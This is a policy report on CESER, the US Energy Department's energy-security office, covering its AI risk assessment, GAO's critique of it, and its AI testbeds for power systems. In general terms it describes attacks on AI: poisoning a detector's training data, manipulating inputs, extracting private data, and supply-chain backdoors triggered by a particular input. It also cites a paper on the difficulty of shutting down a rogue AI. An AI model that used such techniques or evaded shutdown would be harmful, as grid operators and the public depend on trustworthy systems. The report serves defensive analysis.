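# The US Energy Department's CESER office and AI risks to energy infrastructure

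## What CESER is and what it can do

The US Department of Energy's Office of Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response (CESER) is responsible for the security of the country's electricity, oil and natural gas systems. It prepares for cyberattacks, physical attacks and natural disasters, and coordinates the federal response when one of them cuts off power or fuel. Private companies and local public bodies own most of this infrastructure, and CESER does not regulate them. It works through research funding, threat intelligence, training and emergency powers delegated by the Secretary of Energy. In 2024 CESER published the federal government's first assessment of AI's potential benefits and risks for energy systems, and since 2025 it has shifted its research towards AI.

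### Operational technology

Power and fuel systems depend on operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. Examples include the relay that senses a fault on a transmission line and opens a breaker, the controller that governs a turbine's speed, and the system that lets a pipeline operator shut a valve a hundred miles away. A utility's billing system, by contrast, is ordinary information technology. Changing an OT command, setting or sensor reading changes how the equipment behaves. For example, a breaker opens and a district loses power, or a valve closes while oil is flowing and the pressure behind it jumps. The physical result is the same whether the bad command came from an attacker, a faulty software update or an AI model's mistake.

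In *Testimony of Assistant Secretary Karen S. Evans* (2019), Evans, then the head of CESER, warned the Senate that cyber incidents could interrupt supply, damage highly specialised equipment and threaten human safety. She cited the intelligence agencies' judgement that China could disrupt a gas pipeline for days to weeks, and that Russia could disrupt an electrical distribution network for at least a few hours, as had happened in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016.

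Standard computer security measures are poorly suited to OT. A power system has to run continuously, so its computers can't simply restart overnight to install a patch, as office computers can. Its parts are spread over wide areas, some in places where a passer-by could tamper with them. Many control functions cannot tolerate delay, so a security tool that stops messages to inspect them may cause problems. Even scanning the network for weaknesses is often difficult, as Evans pointed out. CODEF, a project CESER was funding at the time, aimed to build software that would predict each command's effect on the control system and block any command that would cause damage. The software would do this regardless of who sent the command, so it would work against malicious employees as well as outside intruders.

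### Founding and leadership

Energy Secretary Rick Perry created CESER on 14 February 2018. He wanted the department to pay more attention to infrastructure protection and better coordinate preparedness and response, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Rick Perry Forms New Office of Cybersecurity, Energy Security* (2018). President Trump's budget request for the following fiscal year included $96 million for the office. Its first two divisions, Infrastructure Security and Energy Restoration, and Cybersecurity for Energy Delivery Systems, came from the department's existing Office of Electricity Delivery and Energy Reliability. A good deal of CESER's early work involved natural disasters. In 2018 it responded to six hurricanes, three wildfires, two typhoons, a cyclone, an earthquake and a volcanic eruption.

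Perry's plan put an assistant secretary in charge, a rank that requires Senate confirmation. The Senate confirmed Karen Evans, a former chief information officer of the department, on 28 August 2018, and she took office on 4 September (Department of Energy, *Karen Evans Sworn in as DOE Assistant Secretary*, 2018). She is still the only head of CESER the Senate has confirmed. The Biden administration made the post a directorship, which needs no confirmation.

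Members of both parties objected. In a letter of 25 March 2021, published in the Office of Sen. Jim Risch's *Risch, King Urge Energy Department* (2021), senators urged the new Energy Secretary, Jennifer Granholm, to keep an assistant secretary in charge. Granholm replied, in remarks The Record later quoted, that emergencies are best left to stable, professional staff who already know the industry and "do not have to go through a learning curve when crises happen". At a Senate hearing that June, she confirmed that a career official would continue to run the office, according to FCW's *Granholm refocuses Energy's cyber shop* (2021). That official was Puesh Kumar. Sponsors of a bill to restore the old rank later cited the 2021 ransomware attack on the Colonial fuel pipeline as a reason to act, according to Government Executive's *Lawmakers Move to Elevate Leadership of Energy’s Cyber Office*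 (2023).

Kumar's tenure of nearly four years is decent evidence for Granholm's side, but the turnover since then is not. Kumar left in March 2025, for reasons Miller (2025) described as unclear in *Top DOE cyber official exits*, and three people have led the office since. Alex Fitzsimmons was director from May 2025 to May 2026 and, for part of that time, also acting under secretary of energy. In March 2026 he released the office's first five-year strategic plan, summarised in the Department of Energy's *CESER Prioritizes American Energy Dominance and Infrastructure Hardening in New Strategic Plan* (2026). Two months later he moved to a more senior post in the department. His deputy, Emily Burdick, was acting director until 29 July 2026, when the department appointed Andrew McClure, a cybersecurity investor and former Marine Corps intelligence officer, as announced in the Department of Energy's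 *CESER Appoints Director Committed to Strengthening and Securing the U.S. Energy Sector* (2026). Burdick is now principal deputy.

The House of Representatives has since sided with the senators, passing the Energy Emergency Leadership Act by voice vote on 29 June 2026 (Quiñones and Cheuk, 2026, *Energy infrastructure security bills clear the House*). The bill would create a Senate-confirmed Assistant Secretary for Energy Emergency and Cybersecurity. A House vote alone does not make the bill law, and McClure arrived a month later as a director.

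### The lead agency for the energy sector

The federal government divides critical infrastructure into sixteen sectors, including energy, water and finance, and gives each a lead agency. The Energy Department is the lead agency for energy. Its role began as presidential policy, and Congress later put it into law in two steps.

The Fixing America's Surface Transportation Act of 2015, or FAST Act, a transport law with energy security provisions, made the Department of Energy the "Sector-Specific Agency" for the energy sector's cybersecurity. It also told the Secretary of Energy to coordinate with the Department of Homeland Security and to help companies find vulnerabilities and limit the damage from incidents. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2021, which became law on 1 January 2021, amended the Homeland Security Act to replace the old title with "Sector Risk Management Agency" (SRMA)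 and list the agency's duties. An SRMA assesses the risks to its sector, helps owners and operators manage them, serves as their day-to-day federal contact, shares threat information and supports the response to incidents. The Secretary of Energy has delegated the role to CESER, according to the department's *Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, the office's annual budget request to Congress.

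These duties require CESER to offer help, which companies can mostly decline. In fiscal 2027, the office plans to conduct three to seven detailed site assessments at energy companies that serve national security facilities, give tailored assistance and training to 30 to 40 critical utilities, and teach at least 200 people how to handle cyber incidents that affect OT. The United States has roughly 3,000 electric utilities. CESER can work closely with a few dozen a year, so its influence on the rest depends on the information, tools and exercises it can spread through the industry.

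In 2018, one of the exercises, Liberty Eclipse, started with a tabletop discussion of who would do what after a major cyberattack. It then moved to Plum Island, New York, for seven days, where DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested technology for restarting a blacked-out grid while an attack was still under way.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, works across all critical infrastructure sectors. If a researcher finds a flaw in a controller that water plants, factories and power stations all use, CISA's job is to warn everyone who has one, while CESER's is to work out what the flaw means for a substation or a refinery and help the owners fix it without shutting down. During a major cyber incident, under the arrangements that Evans described in 2019, Homeland Security and the FBI lead the federal response, and the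 Energy Department supplies knowledge of the energy sector. Senior people from government and industry also meet through standing councils: one for electricity companies, one for oil and gas companies, and a government council that the Energy Department and Homeland Security lead together.

Technical information is shared more automatically. Utilities that join the Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP) allow sensors on their networks. The Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center, an industry body, administers the programme, and participating utilities pay for most of it. The Energy Department's intelligence analysts add what they and the wider intelligence community know about the attackers. Homeland Security runs a separate exchange in which companies and government share technical signs of an attack, which also feed into the CRISP analysis. Warnings can therefore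 pass in both directions between power companies and organisations outside the energy sector.

By 2019 the companies in CRISP supplied more than 75 percent of electricity customers in the continental United States. CRISP's sensors monitor information technology networks, so they may catch an intruder in a utility's business systems but miss a malicious command to a breaker. Evans told the Senate that the department was piloting an equivalent for operational technology. The 2027 budget request still describes CRISP as a monitor of information technology networks, with plans to add data from cloud services. CESER has also opened the Energy Threat Analysis Center, where government and company analysts study threats together.

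All of this relies on CISA doing its half of the work. In November 2026, when President Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the data company Palantir, to run CISA, the agency was rebuilding after staff cuts and had gone nearly 22 months without a permanent director, according to *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

### Emergency powers and regulation

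CESER administers two emergency powers under the Federal Power Act, the main federal law on electricity. Section 202(c) lets the Secretary of Energy order power plants to run, or companies to connect their systems and deliver electricity, when demand surges or supply falls short. Section 215A, which the FAST Act added in 2015, covers what the law calls a grid security emergency, such as a cyberattack, a physical attack or a severe geomagnetic storm. Once the President declares one, the Secretary can order companies to take the measures needed to protect or restore critical electric infrastructure. CESER also handles the department's role under other emergency laws, including waivers that let foreign ships carry fuel between American ports.

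Some legal scholars dispute some of the department's uses of section 202(c). In May 2025 it ordered Consumers Energy, a Michigan utility, to halt the planned retirement of its J.H. Campbell power plant. *The President and the Power Grid*, an essay in the *Michigan Law Review*, describes the order as part of a shift in control over the grid from expert agencies to the President, and warns of heavy financial costs and serious environmental harm.

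None of these powers lets CESER write lasting security rules, a job Congress gave to others in 2005. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit body, drafts reliability standards for the grid, including cybersecurity standards on matters such as who may access control systems and how companies handle software patches. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves the standards, which makes them mandatory, and can direct NERC to write new ones. NERC and its regional bodies audit companies and impose fines, subject to FERC's review. FERC is formally part of the Energy Department but makes its decisions independently of the Secretary.

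The NERC standards cover only the bulk power system, meaning large power plants and high-voltage lines. State commissions oversee most local distribution, and the Transportation Security Administration has issued cybersecurity directives for pipelines since the Colonial attack. So if CESER concluded that utilities should test every AI tool before using it in a control room, it could publish that advice and pay for the testing methods, but it would have to persuade one of these regulators to make the tests compulsory.

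The emergency powers also don't give officials a quick way to shut down an AI system. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper from October (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), argues that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the electricity to an out-of-control AI system at speed. If the companies involved refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court. Cutting the grid connection might not work anyway, since backup generation kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. The wording of the Federal Power Act gives some support to the legal argument. Section 202(c) is about getting electricity to where it is needed, and section 215A is about protecting the grid. Section 215A might apply to an AI system that was attacking the grid, but either section would be much harder to apply to one doing harm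 elsewhere.

### Budget, staff and laboratories

CESER is small for an office with this remit. It had $200 million in fiscal 2025 and $190 million in fiscal 2026, and the administration has requested $160.2 million for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. The request is a poor guide to the office's final budget, because Congress sets the amount and has recently provided more than the White House requested. The Department of Energy's *Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response FY 2026 Congressional Justification* shows that the administration wanted to cut CESER to $150 million for 2026, but Congress provided $40 million more.

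The proposed 2027 cut would fall entirely on the part of the budget that pays for research, equipment testing and security upgrades. The request reorganises the office's programmes into two groups, and the department has recalculated the 2026 figures to match. On that basis, funding for hardening infrastructure and developing technology would drop from $128 million to $97 million, while funding for threat analysis and incident response would rise by about $1 million.

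CESER pays for 67 full-time staff, down from 73 in 2025. Of these, 58 are on its own books and nine work at the National Energy Technology Laboratory. In 2026 that meant about $2.8 million of budget for each member of staff, which is only workable because other people do most of the technical work. Many of them are at the national laboratories, the department's 17 research centres. Ten of the laboratories shared about $128.5 million from CESER in 2026, roughly two-thirds of its budget. Five of them took just over half of the budget between them:

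| CESER funding, $ million | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Livermore | 42.75 | 22.79 | 26.10 |
| Oak Ridge | 12.58 | 22.14 | 13.35 |
| Idaho | 24.08 | 20.52 | 17.88 |
| Sandia | 14.73 | 16.55 | 11.83 |
| Pacific Northwest | 15.28 | 16.45 | 12.06 |
| All ten laboratories | 140.22 | 128.54 | 106.04 |

The amounts vary a lot from year to year. Livermore's CESER funding fell by nearly half between 2025 and 2026, while Oak Ridge's rose by three-quarters. The laboratories also use the money for different purposes. Almost all of Sandia's 2026 funding was for risk management tools and technology, while more than half of Oak Ridge's was for emergency response and restoration.

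Industry groups and universities also lead some of the research, and CESER shares the cost. One of these projects used machine learning years before the office had an AI programme. The National Rural Electric Cooperative Association, which represents small customer-owned utilities, set out to build a system called Essence that would monitor all the traffic on a utility's network, learn its normal patterns and flag departures from them. By early 2019 the association had a working prototype and had engaged four partners to sell products based on it.

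## The 2024 assessment of AI risks to energy infrastructure

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a wide-ranging order on AI. It required each Sector Risk Management Agency to assess, within 90 days and at least once a year after that, how the use of AI could endanger its sector and what might reduce the danger. The agencies had to send their results to the Department of Homeland Security and coordinate with CISA, which would consider risks that spread between sectors, such as a power failure that stops a city's water pumps. The first assessments were due on 29 January 2024.

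CESER assessed AI risks for the energy sector with support from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and input from energy companies. The public has seen only a summary, released on 29 April 2024. CESER called the underlying assessment "interim" and promised an updated one by the end of the year, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Delivers Initial Risk Assessment on Artificial Intelligence for Critical Energy Infrastructure* (2024). Keeping the full version private makes sense because a detailed list of weak points would be useful to an attacker, but it also means outsiders can't check how CESER reached its conclusions.

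### Uses of AI

The summary covers ten broad sets of AI applications, which CESER expected to improve nearly every part of the energy sector, including its security and reliability. Homeland Security also grouped more than 150 beneficial uses from all the sectors' assessments into ten categories, which give a fair idea of the range. Some involve monitoring how a system is operating, detecting unusual events and guarding sites. Others involve forecasting, simulation, research and the design of new systems. The rest involve optimising performance, automating routine tasks and answering customers' questions.

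The consequences of a mistake vary widely across that list. A chatbot that misreads a billing question annoys one customer, while a bad forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand could leave a grid operator short of power plants.

### Four categories of risk

CESER's first category of risk is unintentional failure, in which an AI system goes wrong without being attacked. This can happen through bias, extrapolation or misalignment.

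Bias is a systematic error, often caused by unrepresentative training data. For example, a model that predicts power outages might be trained mostly on data from suburbs with many smart meters, and then underestimate outages in rural areas with few sensors.

Extrapolation means applying a model to conditions outside its training data. Suppose a utility's forecasting model was trained only on winters that stayed above −10°C, in which each degree of cooling added 100 megawatts of demand. Then a cold snap reaches −20°C. Below −10°C, many heat pumps turn on their electric backup heaters, so each further degree adds 200 megawatts. The model's forecast is 1,000 megawatts too low, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, on a day when the utility has very little spare power.

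Misalignment occurs when a system pursues a different goal from the one its owners want. If engineers tell a model to minimise operating costs but forget to include wear on equipment, it may meet that goal by running transformers hot for years.

CESER also put AI's own energy use under this heading, where it fits a little awkwardly. Data centres add to grid demand even when their models work perfectly, so better testing would not remove the problem.

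The second category is adversarial attacks, in which someone deliberately manipulates an AI model or extracts information from it. An attacker might insert false readings into the data that a utility uses to train an intrusion detector, so that the detector treats the attacker's activity as normal. An attacker might also alter the sensor readings that a trained model receives, or query a model repeatedly to work out private details of the grid it was trained on.

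The third category, hostile applications of AI, covers attacks on energy systems that use AI as a tool. A utility faces these even if it has never bought an AI product. CESER was concerned about the amount of energy data already public, and planned to work with the industry to examine how AI tools might make that data more useful to an attacker. Maps, regulatory filings and equipment lists may be harmless separately, and combining them used to take an analyst a long time. The category looks less speculative now than in 2024. Starks (2026), in *AI-fueled attacks pose ‘active threat’ to water, other sectors, U.S. agencies warn*, reported in August that federal agencies had warned of hackers using AI-generated scripts against Siemens industrial controllers.

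The last category is compromise of the AI software supply chain. Few utilities build their own models from scratch. Most buy products that contain other people's code, data and trained models, and an attacker who tampers with one of those components could reach every customer at once. A utility that tests its own network carefully could still install a compromised product.

CISA had given the agencies a simpler scheme in December 2023, with three categories: attacks using AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in design and implementation. CESER's main change was to make the supply chain a separate category. That makes sense for an industry with thousands of small companies and few suppliers, because supply chain risks need a different remedy. A utility can restrict access to its own model, but it needs the vendor's cooperation to find out what went into a product. The categories had some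 influence on AI-FORTS, CESER's later AI research programme, which uses similar ones.

### The main judgements

CESER concluded that most of these risks could be mitigated. It thought human supervision mattered most where an AI system acts on equipment rather than giving advice. It considered autonomous control of energy systems unlikely in the near future. It also saw a need for regularly updated best-practice guidance.

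The prediction about autonomy matched what other agencies were hearing. Companies across the sectors had adopted AI mainly for functions that were already partly automated, and expected to use it for more complex ones later. The prediction has held up fairly well, but by December 2025 some modern industrial controllers were running small pre-trained models for tasks such as detecting anomalies, balancing loads and keeping equipment in a safe state, according to CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Those models are far less capable than an AI system that runs a grid, but they operate one level above the sensors and switches, where a person is unlikely to review each decision.

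Human supervision is also a limited safeguard. CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely on AI may lose the skill to run equipment manually, and may miss a safety problem that the AI has missed. False alarms also distract operators and add to their workload. Supervision therefore only helps if operators have enough time, practice and independent information to challenge the AI. An operator who approves hundreds of AI recommendations a shift is not supervising the AI effectively.

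### The Government Accountability Office's review

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined all 17 assessments that the agencies had submitted, one for each of the sixteen sectors and one for election infrastructure. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published that December, compared each assessment with six activities that GAO had drawn from federal guidance on risk, and found that none had completed all six.

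| Activity | Results for the 17 assessments |
|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 in full, 2 in part |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 in full |
| Identify potential risks | 16 in part, 1 not at all |
| Evaluate the level of risk | None in full |
| Identify ways to reduce risks | 16 in full, 1 not at all |
| Match those measures to the risks | 7 in part, 10 not at all |

By GAO's standard, an agency fully identifies a risk when it describes the threat, the vulnerability it exploits, its likelihood of success and the harm it would cause. The level of risk combines likelihood and harm. Most agencies described threats, vulnerabilities and harm, but only one gave likelihoods. That agency must have omitted something else, because GAO found that none of the 17 fully identified risks.

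GAO did not say which agency received which ratings, because the assessments might contain sensitive information. But it found that all 17 assessments, including CESER's, fully identified uses of AI. None fully identified the risks, fully evaluated their level or fully matched its proposed measures to them.

The review also leaves unclear whether CESER's assessment was the only one of the 17 to include likelihoods, and whether it was among the seven that made some attempt to match measures to risks or the ten that made none. The marks don't show whether CESER was right about the risks it described, because an agency could complete all six activities and still misjudge every probability.

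The agencies had a reasonable defence. They told GAO that 90 days was very little time for the assessments, and most said that uses of AI were changing quickly and that data on them was scarce. Most had also followed the template that CISA gave them in late 2023, which did not ask them to estimate likelihoods or levels of risk, or to match remedies to risks. Of the 18 industry councils that GAO surveyed, 17 said the agencies had asked for their views, so lack of consultation was not the main problem. The Energy Department sent GAO only technical comments on a draft of the review, so the review does not record the department's view of the criticism.

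The template explains much of the assessment's treatment of likelihood but doesn't fully excuse it. Likelihood is a well-known part of risk assessment, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal body that publishes technical standards, had issued a guide to the subject in 2012. Ninety days may be too short for good estimates, but it is long enough to sort risks into "likely", "unlikely" and "very unlikely", and to explain why.

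### Why likelihood matters

A utility might face two AI risks. In the first, its forecasting tool makes a bad error and the utility has to buy emergency power. This has a 10 percent chance in any year and would cost $5 million. In the second, an attacker manipulates an AI system that controls substation equipment and destroys several large transformers. This has a 0.05 percent chance in any year and would cost $500 million.

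By impact alone, the attack is a hundred times worse. Multiplying each cost by its probability gives a different order:

- Forecasting error: 0.10 × $5 million = $500,000 a year
- Attack on the substation system: 0.0005 × $500 million = $250,000 a year

If the utility could eliminate either risk for $300,000 a year, then on these figures the spending would save more than it costs for the forecasting tool but less than it costs for the substation system. An assessment that described only the harm would lead the utility to spend the money on the wrong risk.

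A reasonable objection is that nobody knows the probabilities. CISA officials told GAO that there was little historical data on AI in these sectors, and that this might not change. If the true chance of the substation attack were 0.1 percent, the two risks would have the same expected cost, and no analyst can reliably tell a once-in-2,000-years event from a once-in-1,000-years one. Expected cost is also not the only consideration. A $500 million loss might bankrupt a small utility, and much of the cost of a long blackout falls on its customers, so a cautious company could sensibly pay extra to avoid it.

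Still, omitting the estimate doesn't remove the uncertainty. The utility has to spend its money somewhere, and its choice implies a view about which risks are likely. A rough range at least lets other people see that view and argue with it. In this example, the range would show that the decision depends heavily on how hard the substation system is to attack, which the utility could pay engineers to test.

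### After the assessment

CISA improved its template in August 2024, asking agencies to define specific threats, vulnerabilities and consequences, connect remedies to particular uses of AI, and express some risks as percentages or rankings. GAO found that the template still did not fully address likelihood or the level of risk, and recommended that Homeland Security fix this quickly and share the result with every agency. Homeland Security agreed and expected to issue the extra guidance by 31 March 2025, two months after the agencies' second assessments were due.

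CESER planned to hold listening sessions with energy companies and technical experts in the summer of 2024 and use them to build on the interim assessment. It does not appear to have published any account of those sessions, or the update it promised for the end of the year.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, days before the second round was due. Three days later he signed another order, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, directing agencies to find any actions taken under Biden's order that conflicted with the new AI policy and to suspend, revise or rescind them as appropriate. CESER still has a general legal duty to assess risks to the energy sector, but the requirement for a yearly assessment of AI risks ended after one round.

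GAO's recommendation was still open in February 2026, and Homeland Security had moved its target date to 31 March 2027, two years later than first planned. According to GAO, Homeland Security attributed the delay to a March 2025 executive order, which led to a pause in carrying out the government's 2024 infrastructure security policy while officials reviewed it. They did not expect final guidance until June 2026, and agencies would need more time to act on it. Homeland Security may eventually produce a good template, but no executive order still requires the assessments it is meant for.

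### What now fills the gap

CISA's *Principles*, published in December 2025, is federal guidance for operators on AI in control systems. It tells them to understand AI's particular risks, ask whether they have a good reason to use it in operational technology at all, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. The advice is more practical than a list of risk categories. For example, it distinguishes between the predictive models that companies typically use close to physical equipment and the large language models they typically use on business networks, sometimes with data exported from the control systems.

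The guidance from CISA and its partners also does some of what GAO found missing in 2024. It lists each risk with its possible effects on operations and the sections that explain how to reduce it. One entry covers model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as conditions move away from its training data. A plant that changes its production process might see this within weeks. The listed effects include lost productivity and reduced safety, and the remedy is continued monitoring after installation. The entries do not rank the risks or estimate their likelihood, which would be hard to do for every industry at once. The guidance largely excludes attackers who use AI, because it is about AI that operators install themselves.

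Nine agencies wrote it, three from the United States (CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI) and the others from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The Energy Department is not among them, which is strange given that CESER had already studied the same subject for one of the sectors most affected. The department does work with CISA on control systems. In April 2026 it joined in publishing a guide, announced by CISA (2026), on applying "zero trust" (checking every user and device instead of trusting those already inside the network) to operational technology.

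A June 2026 executive order directs Homeland Security, through CISA, to support AI-enabled defensive tools and make it easier for infrastructure operators to obtain cybersecurity tools and services, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). A utility with a small security team may find this help more useful than another federal risk assessment, though it would still have to decide which of its systems to protect first.

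Outside critics think the government is moving too slowly. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), argues that infrastructure companies are adopting AI faster than anyone is building safeguards, and that few guardrails exist for the worst risks. It compares the situation with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and notes that the industry has struggled with cyber threats ever since. It calls for protective measures before AI becomes so embedded that removing or repairing it costs too much.

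Pendleton and colleagues expect AI gradually to replace human labour, leaving fewer chances for people to step in or reverse a decision. If they are right, the safeguard that CESER emphasised most in 2024 will weaken as adoption grows. They also note that AI needs power, water and telecommunications, while the companies that supply these increasingly need AI. A failed control system could therefore cut power to the data centre that runs it. The comparison with the internet is a good argument for acting early, but it doesn't show which uses of AI a utility should restrict, since many of the connections that utilities made in the 1990s were worth having.

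CESER's nearest replacement for the yearly assessment is a planned National Energy Sector Risk Register. In its 2027 budget request, the Department of Energy says the register will "catalog and grade" all kinds of threats to the sector, including supply chain weaknesses, dependencies between systems and adversaries who use AI. GAO found the grading incomplete in all 17 assessments. Putting AI threats on the same scale as hurricanes and substation shootings would also be better than a separate AI report, because utilities pay for protection against all of them from one budget.

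Whether the register can do this depends on details missing from the budget request, including how CESER will grade the threats and how much of the result it will publish. The only AI threat the request mentions for the register is adversaries' use of AI. CESER would have to decide to include threats that involve no adversary, such as a forecasting model that fails in a cold snap.

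## Testing and building AI for grid security with the national laboratories

Before CESER had an AI programme, it paid for most of its security research through its Cybersecurity for Energy Delivery Systems division. Machine learning was one of several techniques used in this research.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory leads a CESER-funded project to develop machine-learning tools that detect attacks on inverters and limit the damage, according to *Security of Artificial Intelligence*, from the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR). Inverters turn direct current from solar panels and batteries into the alternating current that the grid uses. An attacker who controlled thousands of rooftop inverters could disturb the voltage across a whole district. NLR is a partner in the project, along with Siemens, Cornell Tech and the research arm of the rural electric cooperatives' association.

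The partners planned to first write the algorithms and build a testbed connecting them to real hardware, then test and refine the algorithms in a second phase. NLR and Cornell Tech are also developing a structured way to attack the AI models, because a detector is of limited use if an intruder can fool it.

### AI-FORTS and its budget

CESER now runs its AI research through a programme called AI-FORTS. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems* sets out the programme's three aims. The first, security from AI, is to defend energy systems against attackers who use AI. The second, security with AI, is to use AI for defence, for example to spot intruders, help staff respond to an incident or keep equipment running during an attack. The third, security of AI, is to protect the models energy companies use from manipulation.

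These three aims address attacks more than accidents. CESER wants the AI in energy systems to be trustworthy, but none of the aims is mainly about models that fail without being attacked, which was the first category of risk in the 2024 assessment.

For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $27 million for technology development, the part of CESER's budget that includes AI-FORTS. That money would also pay for research on wildfires, hurricanes, earthquakes, substation shootings and electromagnetic pulses, and the request doesn't specify how much would go to AI. In the request, the Department of Energy describes a shift from "more traditional cybersecurity R&D to focused research on AI dominance". MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, pointed out that the previous year's request had spread research over a wider range of threats.

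The administration argues that a persistent attacker will eventually get in, so energy companies need tools that detect an intrusion quickly and keep power flowing despite it. AI could help with both. A reasonable counterargument is that attackers who use AI still often get in through ordinary weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices, and research on those weaknesses protects against every kind of attacker. But the shift is less drastic than it sounds, because the request also includes $70 million for hardening infrastructure, much of which would go to conventional work such as site assessments, equipment testing and training.

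Congress has so far objected more to the size of the budget than to its direction. The House Appropriations Committee proposed keeping CESER's funding at its 2026 level rather than cutting it as requested. It approved the bill by 34 votes to 25 on 20 May 2026, according to the American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities. The committee also told the department to look into AI tools that automate cybersecurity compliance and risk management, including for small utilities. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own bill on 12 November, and the two chambers still have to agree on a final amount.

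CESER presents its AI work as part of the Genesis Mission, the department's programme to speed up research by combining supercomputers, experimental facilities, datasets and AI in one platform. The mission also funds AI tools to manage grid operations, speed up studies of new grid connections and support operators in real time (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*).

The Genesis Mission is much bigger than AI-FORTS. The department has announced $293 million in competitive funding for 26 of the mission's challenges, which include cybersecurity for AI-driven tools. It also requested $1.2 billion for a new office to oversee the mission, which the House committee left out of its bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026). Only part of this money concerns the grid, but the department could still fund new uses of AI on the grid faster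 than ways to test them, the same imbalance that Pendleton and colleagues see in infrastructure companies.

### Mjölnir

CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory launched the Mjölnir AI Testbed in April 2026. It tests AI models that support energy operations, planning and grid management, according to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026). Utilities, grid operators, vendors and researchers can upload a model and run a set of adversarial attacks against it. The platform then shows how the attacks affect the model and measures how easily they manipulate it or extract information from it.

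CESER's announcement doesn't list the attacks, but standard tests of this kind are fairly simple. To measure robustness, a tester records a model's answers on clean data, alters the data slightly and counts how many answers become wrong. To measure leakage, a tester might show the model a set of records, half of which were in its training data, and use its responses to guess which records those were. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, so a score of 80 percent would mean the model revealed a lot about its training data.

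Running the same tests on several models lets a buyer compare them. Suppose a utility is choosing between two fault detectors:

| Hypothetical detector | Correct on clean data | Correct on manipulated data |
|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 70% |
| B | 96% | 91% |

An ordinary test would favour A, because B scores 2 percentage points lower on clean data, though it scores 21 points higher on manipulated data. If every error did the same harm, B would be better only if attackers manipulated more than about 9 percent of the readings, which is a lot. But an error during an attack could do far more harm than one during normal operation, so B might be worth choosing even if attacks were rare.

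A good score reflects only the attacks that the tester tried. Someone who tampers with a model before the utility buys it could make it behave normally until it receives a particular input, and a general set of tests might never include that input. FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* noted that OpenAI had a near miss that same month after a supply-chain attack infected a popular open-source library. A utility that uses a vendor's model over the internet may not have a copy to upload to the testbed, so it would need the vendor's cooperation.

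### Stormbreaker

Large language models (LLMs) and agentic AI, which plans and takes a series of actions with software tools, are harder to test. Their performance depends on the underlying model, its instructions, the user's prompt, any guidance on particular skills, the available tools and the environment. A conventional benchmark gives different models the same fixed set of problems, so it varies only the underlying model. A model that does well on the benchmark may do badly once a utility gives it different tools.

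In July 2026, CESER and Livermore announced Stormbreaker, an extension of Mjölnir that tests LLMs and agents in power systems and operational technology. It uses two main methods, according to the Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026).

One is configuration transfer, in which the tester changes one or more components and measures the effect. For example, a tester might ask an agent to find out why a breaker opened, first with access only to the event log and then with a substation diagram as well. If everything else stays the same and the success rate rises from 50 to 80 percent, the diagram probably caused the improvement. The tester would need to run each version many times, because an LLM can give different answers to the same question.

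The number of tests needed to cover every combination grows quickly. Six components with three options each have 3⁶ = 729 combinations. Changing one component at a time from a baseline takes only 13 tests, but it can miss problems that appear only when two changes occur together. For example, an agent might be safe with either a new tool or looser instructions, but unsafe with both.

The other method, limit discovery, makes a task progressively harder until the AI fails. The breaker problem might begin with five devices and a complete log, then move to 50 devices, missing entries and a false reading planted by an attacker. A utility learns more from this than from a passing score, because an agent that fails at 60 devices might be fine for a small substation but dangerous in a large one.

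Stormbreaker can test attack skills as well as defensive ones, so CESER could use it to estimate how much an LLM would help someone trying to break into a control system. CESER would need to update the estimate regularly, since a newer model might get past the point where the last one failed.

When CESER announced both testbeds, it published no test results and named no utility that had used them. The methods are sensible, but the announcements include no evidence of how well common energy models withstand attack, or whether a good testbed score predicts good performance on a real grid.

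### Sandia's C2E2 detector

CESER has released performance figures for one of its AI tools, a detector called Communications and Cybersecurity for the Energy Edge (C2E2). Sandia National Laboratories proposed the project, and CESER funded it in 2024. The lead researcher, Georgios Fragkos, had earlier helped develop a neural network that could recognise physical damage, a cyberattack or both at once. That network could not locate the problem, which operators need to do to stop an attack.

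Fragkos's team also found that conventional AI missed sophisticated attacks whose effects stayed within normal ranges. For example, one house might report a voltage 4 percent above the standard level while its neighbour on the same short stretch of wire reports one 3 percent below it. Each reading might be acceptable alone, but together they are suspicious because the houses are so close. A detector can notice this only if it has information about how the equipment is connected.

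Engineers used to spend most of their effort collecting, cleaning and organising that information before a machine-learning model could learn from it. Fragkos spent two months on this preparation and reached 85 percent accuracy in detecting threats, according to Sandia Lab News' *Fighting AI with AI to keep the lights on*.

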